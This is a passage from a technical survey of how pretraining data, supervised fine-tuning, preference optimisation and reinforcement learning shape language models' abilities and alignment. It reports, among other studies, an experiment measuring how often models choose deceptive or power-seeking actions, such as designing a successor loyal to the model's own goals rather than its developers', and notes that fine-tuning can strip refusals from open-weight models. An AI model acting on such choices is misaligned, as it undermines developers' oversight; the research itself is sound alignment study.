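If the effect of training depends on the base model's state, the same reinforcement learning should have different effects at different points in pretraining. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints, and trained each checkpoint in several ways.

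After 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning on school mathematics raised a model's pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%, and pass@32 rose as well. From 10 billion tokens on, its pass@1 was about as high as with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, although the model had seen no worked solutions in post-training. When reinforcement learning came after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose but pass@32 fell slightly. Bansal and colleagues conclude that this fall is largely a result of the supervised stage, in which the model has seen solutions to the same problems.

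That can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had skipped supervised fine-tuning and still lost coverage. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at k = 32, below many of the crossovers that Yue and colleagues found. A model that solves every problem 2% of the time would have a pass@32 of only 48%, so pass@32 can rise a lot even if training only makes rare solutions more frequent. The experiment shows that reinforcement learning can make weak skills much more reliable early on, but not that it adds elementary skills or new combinations.

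The early gains were also unreliable. Some runs between 4 and 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude them. On harder competition problems, direct reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning until the researchers added 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to pretraining. Increasing the model to 4 billion weights raised its scores but not its gain from reinforcement learning.

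Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using artificial reasoning tasks whose steps they controlled. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had left room for improvement and the training problems were difficult but within reach. Both camps' findings could be accurate, because reinforcement learning can add little on problems the base model already solves at large k, and the model has nothing to learn from on problems it never solves.

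### The leading models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can make these comparisons because they have the model from just before reinforcement learning, either from an open release or from their own training run. Outsiders don't have that checkpoint for most leading commercial models. When a company's new model scores higher in mathematics than its last one, the gain might come from a better base model, from worked solutions in midtraining or supervised fine-tuning, or from reinforcement learning.

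A high score for the finished model, whether at k = 1 or at a larger k, can't separate these causes without a comparison to an earlier checkpoint. Even if the developer said it had used far more reinforcement learning, outsiders wouldn't know whether the model had learned new combinations or become more reliable. As long as developers withhold their intermediate checkpoints, outsiders can't attribute the gains of 2025 and 2026 to any one stage of training.

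## How pretraining sets the limits of later alignment

Reinforcement learning depends on what a base model can already do, and a model's behavior may similarly depend on its pretraining. The most direct test is to pretrain models on different data, give them all the same post-training, and see whether they still behave differently. This is expensive because each version of the data needs its own pretraining run.

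### Labelling and filtering

Ordinary pretraining teaches a model to imitate text whether or not the text is decent, so post-training has to discourage some of what the model learned. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) was an early attempt to bring human preferences into pretraining.

In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini, Goyal and colleagues keep unsafe text but label it. They score the raw data for safety, then insert a warning token at random positions in every unsafe passage, up to 5% of its length. Safe text never contains the token, so the model should learn to associate it only with unsafe text. When the trained model writes an answer, a search procedure steers it away from continuations that make the warning token likely. In principle this can work at any point in an answer, whereas many refusals depend on the first few words. The method also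 requires training on unsafe text, since otherwise the model could not predict where the warning belongs.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues argue that filtering dangerous knowledge out of the pretraining data builds tamper-resistant safeguards into open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Training a model to refuse leaves that knowledge in place, and a little further training may remove the refusals. If the model never acquired the knowledge, though, an attacker has to teach it.

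Filtering probably makes an attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment on recent news showed that fine-tuning can add facts and that a post-trained model can use new facts from its prompt. A filtered model might therefore still be able to use the right documents if it had access to them.

### Documents about good and bad AI

Conduct is less clear-cut than knowledge, because a developer can't simply leave it out of the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model has read about AI affects how well it behaves as an AI assistant. Their models had 6.9 billion weights and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One full run took about 20,000 processor-hours.

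For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove text that discusses AI or portrays intelligent machines as evil. This removed 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which they replaced with other documents from the same collection. For the other models, they kept the ordinary text and added about 15 million documents written by language models, including news articles, research papers and science fiction. In each document, an AI faces a dilemma and chooses either the good or the bad option. Each model that received these documents throughout training got only those with good choices or only those with bad choices, and they made up about 1% of its data.

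The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a choice between a good and a bad action. In one, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The added documents covered the dilemmas in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to dilemmas the documents didn't cover.

Every model then went through the same supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often the models chose the bad action on the 2,671 questions. The last column is for post-trained models that were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless.

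| Text about AI in the training data | Base model | Post-trained | Post-trained, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| Mostly filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | 27.7% |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Good-AI documents in midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% | 13.8% |
| Good-AI documents at the very end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 9.4% |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 20.9% |
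| Bad-AI documents in midtraining only | 67.2% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| Bad-AI documents at the very end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 42.6% |

Adding documents about AI behaving well throughout training lowered the rate at which the base model chose the bad action by 35.5 percentage points. After post-training, the difference was 21.7 points. On the held-back questions, the post-trained model chose the bad action 9.6% of the time, compared with 29.2% for the model trained on ordinary text, so it hadn't just memorised particular dilemmas. Filtering had a weaker effect, lowering the rate by 13.8 points before post-training and 4.1 points after.

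Documents about AIs behaving badly raised the rate of misaligned behavior after post-training only when they appeared late in training. A model trained on them throughout pretraining ended up better aligned than one trained on ordinary text.

A model that chose at random would score 50%. So would one that always chose the first option, because Tice and colleagues presented the options in both orders. The rise from 44.7% to 50.8% may therefore mean only that the model had become less decisive. Random choice can't explain the scores of 67% and 73% for the late documents, which show a preference for the bad action.

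Models also seem to have learned something fairly narrow from the good-AI documents. Stories with an admirable AI character, including old novels rewritten to give the hero a loyal AI companion, helped much less than documents about the kind of dilemma in the test. Scores on standard personality traits such as extraversion hardly changed, and the documents did not protect models against emergent misalignment. If the documents changed the character that the base model predicts for an AI assistant, as the persona selection model would suggest, they changed only part of it.

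The experiment also didn't fairly test whether post-training could remove the differences, because the safety examples mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language, while the test concerned deception and the pursuit of power. For comparison, Tice and colleagues tested the released Olmo 3 model with 7 billion weights. It chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% of their best model trained on unfiltered text, so a developer evidently doesn't need millions of special documents to reach such a score. But Olmo 3 also had different pretraining data, so it is hard to tell whether its score came from pretraining or post-training.

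### When bad text helps

Tice and colleagues suggest that the surprising result for the bad-AI documents may reflect an effect described in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li and colleagues, 2025), which found that some toxic text in pretraining can make later detoxification work better. Pretraining on such text gives the model a representation of toxic language that later training can act on, so a model trained on very little of it may lack a clear representation to suppress.

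That would explain why early exposure helped and late exposure didn't, if the model needs time to organise what it has read. But part of the improvement came before any post-training. The model that had read bad-AI documents throughout pretraining became much less likely to choose the bad action during the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of bad documents in its data hadn't changed. Tice and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

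Filtering therefore makes more sense for some kinds of text than for others. It suits weapon instructions, because the developer wants to keep that information out of the model. But removing every account of an AI deceiving people may leave the training data with no examples of why an AI would be tempted to deceive, or how one might decide against it. Many of the good-AI documents gave such examples, in which an AI considers the bad option and rejects it.

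### Training as compression

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues that language models are "elastic", meaning that they tend to return to what they learned in pretraining when further training disturbs them. This would explain, in general, why pretraining has such lasting effects.

In this argument, training is a form of data compression, because better prediction means a shorter code. Training a model on several datasets then means finding one code that is short for all of them together, which favours the largest dataset. If pretraining text makes up 99% of the total, storing it 1% less efficiently adds about as much length as storing the remaining text 99% less efficiently.

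Ji and colleagues then ask what happens when someone adds a little new data. Call the pretraining set D₁, the alignment set D₂ and the new data D₃, and let γ₁ and γ₂ measure how well the model compresses the first two. Their theorem is

$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right), \qquad k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}, \quad l = \frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

The symbol Θ means "proportional to, within constant factors". As new data comes in, compression of the alignment set changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining set. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the base model saw 550 billion tokens and supervised fine-tuning covered about 4 billion, so k, the ratio of the two, would be roughly 140. Ji and colleagues compare the two datasets to a stiff spring and a weak spring joined end to end. Pulling on the pair stretches the weak spring, which represents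 the alignment set, much further than the stiff one.

The theorem does not account for the order of training, which is an important flaw. It describes a model trained on all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another, and recent data can have a large influence for that reason alone. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent, but real alignment data overlaps with pretraining text, which is why a base model can finish a refusal that someone else has begun. Ji and colleagues say the main theoretical limitation is their assumption about how probability is spread over possible texts.

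The paper also seems to have a sign problem. It defines γ as a constant minus the compressed length relative to the original, so a higher γ should mean better compression, yet it interprets the rise its theorem predicts as a loss. The case for elasticity therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

### Going back and bouncing back

Ji and colleagues first tested whether it is easier to undo fine-tuning than to continue it. They fine-tuned Llama models on one dataset in three equal parts and saved a checkpoint after each. Then, for every pair of checkpoints, they trained each one on answers generated by the other. Training the later checkpoint on the earlier one's answers gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three models and three datasets.

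The gaps ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and some are too small to mean much. The two directions also use different answers as training text. If the earlier checkpoint's answers are more predictable, they will give a lower loss whichever model trains on them. The result may therefore reflect the text more than any pull towards pretraining.

In the second experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, then on 100 to 2,000 "negative" ones. The examples were favourable and unfavourable film reviews in one task, and safe and unsafe answers in the other. Models trained on more positive examples scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up lower. They call the steep initial fall "rebound", and they think scores then levelled off because the model was close to its pretraining state.

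Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion weights, rebound was stronger in the larger models. It was also stronger in versions of TinyLlama, a small open model, that were pretrained on more data. Both findings fit the theory, since a larger pretraining set should make a model rebound more strongly.

But the negative examples push the model in the same direction as the supposed pull back toward pretraining, so a fall in the score might show either that pull or the model learning to write unfavourable reviews. A control experiment reversed the order, with negative reviews first and positive ones second, and the rebound appeared again. The effect therefore isn't peculiar to positive training, but the control doesn't separate the two explanations. Further training on neutral text would be a better test, because then only the pull toward pretraining would favour one direction.

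### An explanation without the pretraining set

In *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Chen and Dong (2026) explain rebound differently from Ji and colleagues, without setting out to refute them. They call explanations like Ji and colleagues' largely static, because these describe where a model ends up but not how training takes it there.

They define an alignment score S as the probability that the model gives an acceptable answer, and work out how one step of supervised fine-tuning changes it. In the simplest case, for a single position in an answer, the change is proportional to

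$$\pi^+\pi^-\Big[\,\textstyle\sum_i (q_i^+ - q_i^-)\,p_i \;-\; \pi^+\sum_i (q_i^+)^2 \;+\; \pi^-\sum_i (q_i^-)^2\Big]$$

Here π⁺ is the model's current probability of ending up with an acceptable answer, and π⁻ is 1 − π⁺. The next-token distributions are q⁺ for answers that turn out acceptable, q⁻ for unacceptable answers, and p for the new training data. The first sum is the "driving force" of the new data, and the other two make up the "rebound force".

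The sums of squares measure how narrow the model's answers are. Suppose 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, and its unacceptable ones are spread evenly over ten opening words. If all the acceptable answers begin with the same word, the rebound force is −0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.89. If they are also spread evenly over ten words, the force is −0.08. The uniform opening makes the rebound about eleven times as strong. Qi and colleagues found that many chat models refuse in nearly uniform words. In controlled tests on safety training, Huang and colleagues observed behaviour consistent with stronger rebound after less varied training data.

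The name "rebound force" is slightly misleading, because the force acts only when the model is trained further. If the new data matched the model's own answers exactly, the two forces would cancel.

The size of the pretraining set doesn't appear in this formula, so the formula doesn't directly explain why rebound grew with the amount of pretraining data. The formula also works in both directions, so a strongly misaligned model should be just as easy to reverse, which fits the control experiment by Ji and colleagues. It holds only for small steps during which the way training examples influence one another stays fairly stable.

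Huang and colleagues also predict, and report finding, that a model realigns faster the second time. They aligned models, weakened the alignment with other training, then trained them on the alignment data again. If the intermediate training had returned a model to its base state, the second round should have taken as long as the first. Some of the earlier alignment evidently remained, even where the model's behaviour no longer showed it.

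The results of Tice and colleagues also fit poorly with a rule in which only dataset size matters. Models that read bad-AI documents throughout training saw eleven times as many tokens of them as models that read them only in midtraining, yet they chose the bad action far less often after post-training (26.9% against 44.6%), so the timing of the data had more effect than its amount. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on elasticity, reports that individual training examples also differ in how strongly they push a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

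### What post-training makes a model forget

If post-training adds a separate layer, it should leave the base model's knowledge unchanged. An average test score can hide changes, because a model that forgets ten facts and learns ten others keeps the same score. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore compared models question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2026). They counted a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly before a training stage and wrongly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

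They also correct for guessing. On a test with m options, wrong guesses are m − 1 times as common as lucky ones, so the share of lucky answers is roughly the share of wrong answers divided by m − 1. This gives

$$F_{\text{true}} = F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{m-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}})$$

where F is the share of questions forgotten and a is the model's accuracy before or after training. Suppose a model's score on 100 four-option questions rises from 70 to 75, because it lost 10 right answers and gained 15. The correction is 2.5 points, which leaves 7.5% forgotten and 12.5% gained. The average alone would have shown a gain of five.

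They applied this to nearly 30 pairs of models and about 100 sets of questions. They call forgetting low if it is under 10%, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high if it is over 20%.

| Training | Forgotten | Gained |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning of base models | Low to moderate, with peaks in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mostly in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of base models | Similar overall, but high for culture | Larger, mostly in mathematics and logic |
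| Reasoning training of instruction-tuned models, little data | Low | Low, except in mathematics with written answers |
| The same, much more data | Mixed | Mixed |

Larger models generally forgot less. In the last group, training on a broad mix of subjects tended to do less damage than training on code alone. Harmon and colleagues tried to repair the losses by averaging a model's weights with those of an earlier checkpoint, but this didn't reliably help.

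Harmon and colleagues say that a forgotten item, in this sense, may be one the model still knows but no longer produces. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program, or answered with a number when the question asked for a letter, so the study used another model as a judge to allow for this. Many of the gains probably come from following instructions better, so they may not reflect new knowledge either. The prompts also differed, since base models saw a few solved examples first, while instruction-tuned models had to reason from the question alone.

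Random variation can also look like forgetting. Harmon and colleagues sampled answers with some randomness, and their correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses blindly. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering each four-option question correctly, both before and after training. It would appear to forget 16% of the answers and gain 16%, and the correction would remove only 1.3 points from each figure. The result would count as moderate forgetting although the model had not changed. Real models are unlikely to be equally unsure of every question, but some of the reported forgetting is probably noise of this kind.

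The losses in culture and general knowledge are still hard to dismiss as noise or the result of format changes, which should affect other subjects too. Post-training evidently disrupts some of a base model's abilities, but the damage is far smaller than the wholesale loss reported in much of the earlier research on sequential training.

### How much of alignment comes later

The experiments on pretraining data seriously weaken the claim that alignment is only a later addition. Tice and colleagues gave every model the same post-training, and the rate of bad choices afterwards ranged from about 12% to 46%, so the cause of that difference was already in the base models.

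Pretraining doesn't necessarily set a firm limit on behavior. Post-training nearly halved the rate for the model that had read bad-AI documents throughout, even without examples aimed at correcting deception and power-seeking. The limit is firmer for knowledge, because post-training uses far less text than pretraining and can't replace everything a filter removed from the pretraining data.

The distinction between earlier and later training is uncertain here. In the versions with documents "at the very end", the models were trained on about 500 million tokens of these documents after midtraining, less than 0.1% of all their training data. That was enough to change the base model's rate from 44.7% to 0.9% or 73.5%, depending on the version. Tice and colleagues count this as part of base-model training because the model was predicting ordinary documents, but a developer could just as well run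 it as the first step of post-training.

Some developers already address safety in both pretraining and post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filtering sexual content and personal data out of the pretraining text, then training a separate safety model from the pretrained checkpoint and distilling both it and a more capable model into the final model. The report treats the filtering and the later training as parts of the same safety work.

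## How supervised tuning, preference optimisation and safety tuning affect one another

Each stage of post-training starts from the model that the previous stage produced, so it can build on earlier training or partly undo it. Tülu 3 is the easiest model family to follow from stage to stage, because Lambert and colleagues published test scores after every stage for all three sizes.

### Tülu 3 and OLMo from stage to stage

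Each cell in the table lists the scores after SFT, DPO and RLVR, in that order. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers to those of a comparison model.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
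| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
| General chat (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
| Safety (average of six tests) | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

DPO improved general chat the most, almost tripling the smallest model's score. This isn't surprising, since a language model both ranks the answers in the preference pairs and scores the test. DPO also raised the smallest model's MATH score by 10.5 points, which is harder to explain. Lambert and colleagues tried adding preference pairs built from mathematics problems, but these did not improve mathematics and slightly lowered the overall average. The gain seems to have come from more general preferences, perhaps for complete and carefully worked answers.

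RLVR raised scores less, and mostly on the kinds of task it rewarded. In the smallest model, it raised GSM8K by 3.3 points, MATH by 1.7 and IFEval by 1.3, while knowledge and coding scores barely changed. In the largest model, DPO had cut the MATH score by 3.5 points, and RLVR more than recovered that loss.

The first of these scores is for the model after SFT, so they don't show what SFT added to the base model. When Lambert and colleagues left the mathematics data out of SFT, the smallest model's GSM8K score fell from 76.2 to 64.1. When they left out a set of synthetic examples for instructions, mathematics and code, its IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Much of the benefit of SFT evidently depends on which skills the examples cover.

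OLMo 2 went through the same three stages, and for its 32-billion-weight version Walsh and colleagues also applied RLVR to GSM8K, MATH and prompts with precise constraints. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) followed the 7-billion-weight version from the base model onward in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Each of their prompts lists several items, each paired with a one-word task, followed by distracting text and a question about which task belongs to one of the items. The answer is always in the prompt, so the test measures whether a model can use that information, not whether it can recall facts from pretraining.

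| OLMo 2 7B checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials |
|---|---|
| Base model | 194 |
| After SFT | 58 |
| After DPO | 49 |
| After RLVR | 48 |

Post-training removed 146 failures, 136 of them during SFT. The further drop from 58 to 49 could easily be chance, since two samples of 400 trials would often differ by that much. The accuracy of a probe for the right answer also rose during SFT, from 78.7% to 95.3%, and then levelled off. This suggests that SFT made the pairing easier to read from the activations as well as improving the model's answers. The comparison covers only one model, and Ravulapalli and Chadha have not yet released its raw data.

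Their other experiment suggests that later training can damage a skill it doesn't reward. They tested a version of Olmo 3 at several points during reinforcement learning on code. With ten pairs in the prompt, its accuracy fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. The fall is about twice the standard error for 300 trials, so it is probably real. It fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that the final reinforcement learning stage made models more susceptible to misleading cues.

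Some behaviour hardly changes after SFT. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tests how Olmo 3 models choose between gambles and reports no systematic change due to DPO or RLVR. However, several fitted values for the reasoning models were exactly 1,000, apparently the highest the fitting procedure allowed, so any changes beyond that limit would not show.

### Why a pair of checkpoints doesn't isolate an objective

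Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against reading the tables as the effect of SFT, then of DPO, then of reinforcement learning, because the public checkpoints also differ in data, settings and amount of training.

Training settings alone can determine whether a stage helps. Lambert and colleagues applied length-normalised DPO to an early SFT model with an average score of 55.7, using the same preference data each time. The resulting average ranged from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on β, the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. Someone who saw only the worst of these models could conclude that DPO does serious harm.

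Chance and selection also affect the scores. Three SFT runs of the 70-billion-parameter model, differing only in the random seed, had average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6, and Lambert and colleagues continued with the best. The 3.6-point gain from DPO in the released model is only a little larger than the 2.6-point gap between the best and worst of those runs.

The way the software adds up the loss can affect the result, and even a careful rerun can differ from the original in this detail. Suppose a batch contains one answer of 10 tokens and another of 990. If the software averages the loss within each answer and then across the two answers, each token in the short answer counts 99 times as much as each token in the long one. If it sums the loss over all tokens, they all count equally. Lambert and colleagues traced most of a performance gap between two sets of training software to this kind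 of difference. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) describes a rerun of OLMo 2's post-training that averaged the loss, whereas the developers' log for the 1-billion-weight model shows a sum.

Any difference between a base model and an SFT model could also come partly from the prompt when the base model is given example answers. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which compares the stages of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, gave the base models three example answers because base models tend to be unstable when asked a question directly. The examples also carry formatting, so the researchers ran a second version without lists and emphasis marks.

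The checkpoints remain useful for finding where a behaviour first appears. To attribute the behaviour to DPO, researchers would have to start from one SFT model, vary only the loss, and repeat the runs. Even then, the result would apply only to DPO after that particular SFT, because a stage's effect depends on its starting point.

### Why supervised fine-tuning comes first

Preference optimisation compares answers, so SFT affects what it can learn from a model's own answers by changing what the model usually writes. If a model almost never works through a problem in steps, few of the answers it samples will contain steps for a judge to reward. Developers can use other models' answers instead. Lambert and colleagues did this for much of their preference data, but they got better results when some of the pairs included an answer from their own SFT model.

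SFT also supplies the reference model for preference optimisation. In the exact solution with β at 0.2, a one-point reward advantage multiplies an answer's odds by about 148. If step-by-step answers have that advantage, a base model that writes them 0.1% of the time would write them only 13% of the time after preference optimisation. If a little SFT had first raised their share to 50%, the same preferences would raise it above 99%.

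In the OLMo 2 rerun, the KL penalty during reinforcement learning used a frozen copy of the model from the start of that stage as its reference, so the reference changes with each stage. The penalty discourages the model from moving far from the DPO checkpoint, but it does not restore behaviour that DPO has already weakened.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) tested how best to divide a fixed number of training examples between SFT answers and preference pairs. They used totals of up to 20,000 examples and gave SFT all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of them. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on summarisation, helpfulness, following precise instructions and school mathematics.

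With fewer than 1,000 training examples, using them all for SFT worked best. With more examples, it helped to use a larger share for preference pairs. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT. Preference pairs can also be cheaper. In mathematics, each synthetic SFT answer cost about $0.0023, and each preference judgement cost about $0.0011.

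But leaving out SFT altogether worked badly, especially in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. In a test with 10,000 examples, they found that using a tenth or less of the budget for SFT improved results by 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K.

To find out why, they read 50 answers from each model. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even when the system message asked for steps. Applying DPO directly to the base model produced somewhat more reasoning, but the answers still didn't follow the required format, and accuracy barely improved. Training on a thousand SFT examples before DPO fixed this. In an online summary of the work, Raghavendra argues that SFT supplies the style of reasoning, so the weaker preference signal can be used to make the reasoning more accurate.

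The researchers attribute this to the penalty on moving away from the base model. When they weakened the penalty by lowering β, performance in mathematics improved only slightly, so the penalty is probably not the whole cause. Another possible reason is that the DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios. If both answers begin with the same tokens, those tokens contribute equally and cancel out. Pairs in which both answers work in steps would therefore teach the model little about working in steps, however many pairs there were.

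The experiment partly supports the surface view, since a small amount of SFT brought out a format that made later training far more effective. But in mathematics, even the best split of the budget was only modestly better than SFT alone, so SFT must have supplied much of the accuracy too. The study covers models with fewer than 10 billion weights and methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs. The best split may differ when a model keeps generating new answers during training.

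### What carries over to a new rule

The choice between SFT and reinforcement learning may also affect how a model performs in conditions not covered by its training. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods using an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that accepts images as input.

One task was a card game in which the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The test prompt changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, the model followed directions through a city. It trained on compass directions such as "north" and then had to use relative ones such as "left". Further tests changed the colour of the cards or the city. The researchers started with an SFT model and gave it either more SFT or reinforcement learning, with equal computing time.

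| New condition | Starting model | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Relative directions, text only | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Relative directions, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Red cards after training on black | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| Other cities after training on New York | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

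(The rows on relative directions count single steps that the model got right.)

In every case, reinforcement learning improved performance and more SFT reduced it. The largest drop, from 80.8% to 1.3%, happened even though the starting model could already use relative directions. More SFT failed to teach the new rule, and it probably also made the model so used to writing compass points that it stopped following the prompt. Chu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a heavily tuned SFT model fell back on the training rule and later reinforcement learning could not restore its performance under new rules.

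Too little SFT was also a problem. When the researchers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, every run failed because the checking program couldn't score the model's long, rambling answers. Not every base model has this problem. The Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, for instance, were trained with RLVR directly from the base model. A recent base model may have seen enough instructions and worked reasoning in midtraining to produce answers that a program can check.

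The paper's title claims more than results from two tasks and one model can support. During reinforcement learning, a verifier also gave the model feedback that it could use to revise its answer. In the text version of the card game, performance under the new rule improved by 5.99 points when training allowed ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.48 points when it allowed one. Some of the benefit therefore came from practice at correcting mistakes.

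The source of the SFT examples may also matter. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) looks for the cause in the training data and tries to narrow the gap by filtering the examples. It also cites work in which SFT on a stronger model's answers matched or beat reinforcement learning, at least in small models. So Chu and colleagues' results are good evidence that repetitive SFT can make a model rigid, but they don't establish that SFT in general only memorises.

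### Accidental patterns that become habits

Ordinary SFT data can cause a milder form of the same rigidity. Developers assemble it from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour. Prompts in one dataset may happen to share a word or layout that prompts elsewhere lack, and the model can learn to respond to that feature. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) names the problem after these chunks of data.

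They built two tools to study it. The first, SURF, generates prompts by combining features, such as a topic and a tone. A judge model scores each response for a particular fault, and the search then favours features from high-scoring cases. The second, TURF, looks for training answers that resemble a faulty response and counts the features their prompts share. Because Tülu 3's data is public, they could check the suspected causes.

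Elaborate words such as "elucidate" are one trigger that sometimes makes the finished model answer a question about language with code. "Elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the Tülu 3 data, and 85% of those cases come from a single coding dataset, so in training the word would have been a good sign that a prompt called for code.

A model can learn a habit from a few hundred examples and then apply it too widely. Tülu 3 learns who made it from 220 prompts, but it sometimes claims that other companies' models also came from the Allen Institute. It also trains on about 250 examples that correct false claims about inventions, such as the idea that James Watt invented the airplane. As a result, if asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, it may wrongly reply that he didn't.

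Murray and colleagues then changed the training data to test the cause. Tülu 3 wrongly denied true inventions less often when they removed some of the examples with false claims, or added examples in which the claim was true. They also deleted the phrase "I hope it is correct" from the training answers, where it ends 93% of the answers to one kind of two-part mathematics problem. The resulting model never used the phrase, so it evidently came from SFT, not pretraining.

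Some habits also lower test scores. One mathematics dataset used to train Tülu 3 contains many prompts written in LaTeX, a typesetting code for formulas, and 65% of its answers use a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 can't run Python, so it sometimes invents the library's output. When the researchers added LaTeX to mathematics problems without changing their meaning, the model's answers used the library 50% more often and fewer of them were right.

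In a second experiment, they rewrote 1,500 logic problems in the style of Tülu 3's data-extraction examples, which call for very short answers. Tülu 3's answers became 70% shorter on average and its accuracy fell by 14%. The rewriting barely affected a Qwen model of similar size trained on different data, so the drop came from Tülu 3's training and not from harder questions.

Murray and colleagues measured three such habits in the smallest Tülu 3 model after each training stage, including a tendency to give very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The habits generally persisted through DPO and RLVR, though they grew stronger at some points and weaker at others, with no clear pattern. The invented library output also persisted after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The researchers call their evidence on later stages preliminary, and they didn't rerun those stages with different data.

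A habit may survive later training because the losses do little to discourage it. If both answers in a preference pair show the habit, DPO does little to change it. If a program checks only the final answer, a stock phrase at the end doesn't affect the reward. Even an invented calculation can receive the full reward if its result happens to be correct. A habit that usually leads to wrong answers should weaken, but only if the training prompts trigger it often enough.

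Murray and colleagues found similar habits in the two larger Tülu 3 models and in commercial models, so the problem isn't limited to small or older recipes. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered "no" in all 20 trials when they asked "Is 2+5=7?", but in none when they asked "Can 2+5=7?". Outsiders can't search the training data of commercial models, though, so tracing the habits to that data is a guess.

In these results, a change in the prompt's wording can determine whether a model reasons step by step, writes a program or denies a true statement. This makes post-training look shallow in one sense, because a superficial feature of the prompt selects the behaviour, but the behaviours themselves go well beyond format.

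### Where safety training goes

The Tülu 3 models got their safety training mainly from the SFT mix. Leaving out the safety data sharply reduced the smallest model's safety score and also lowered its average on the other eleven tests by about half a point, so safety examples evidently don't have to reduce general ability.

The safety gains were harder to keep. In the two smaller Tülu 3 models, the safety score fell after DPO and again after RLVR, and the smallest lost 7.6 points in total. The judge that rated answers for the preference data didn't score harmlessness separately, which may have favoured helpful answers over refusals in doubtful cases. The safety score is an average of six tests, so the fall alone doesn't show which behaviour became worse. The smallest model still finished at 85.5, about ten points above Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 8B.

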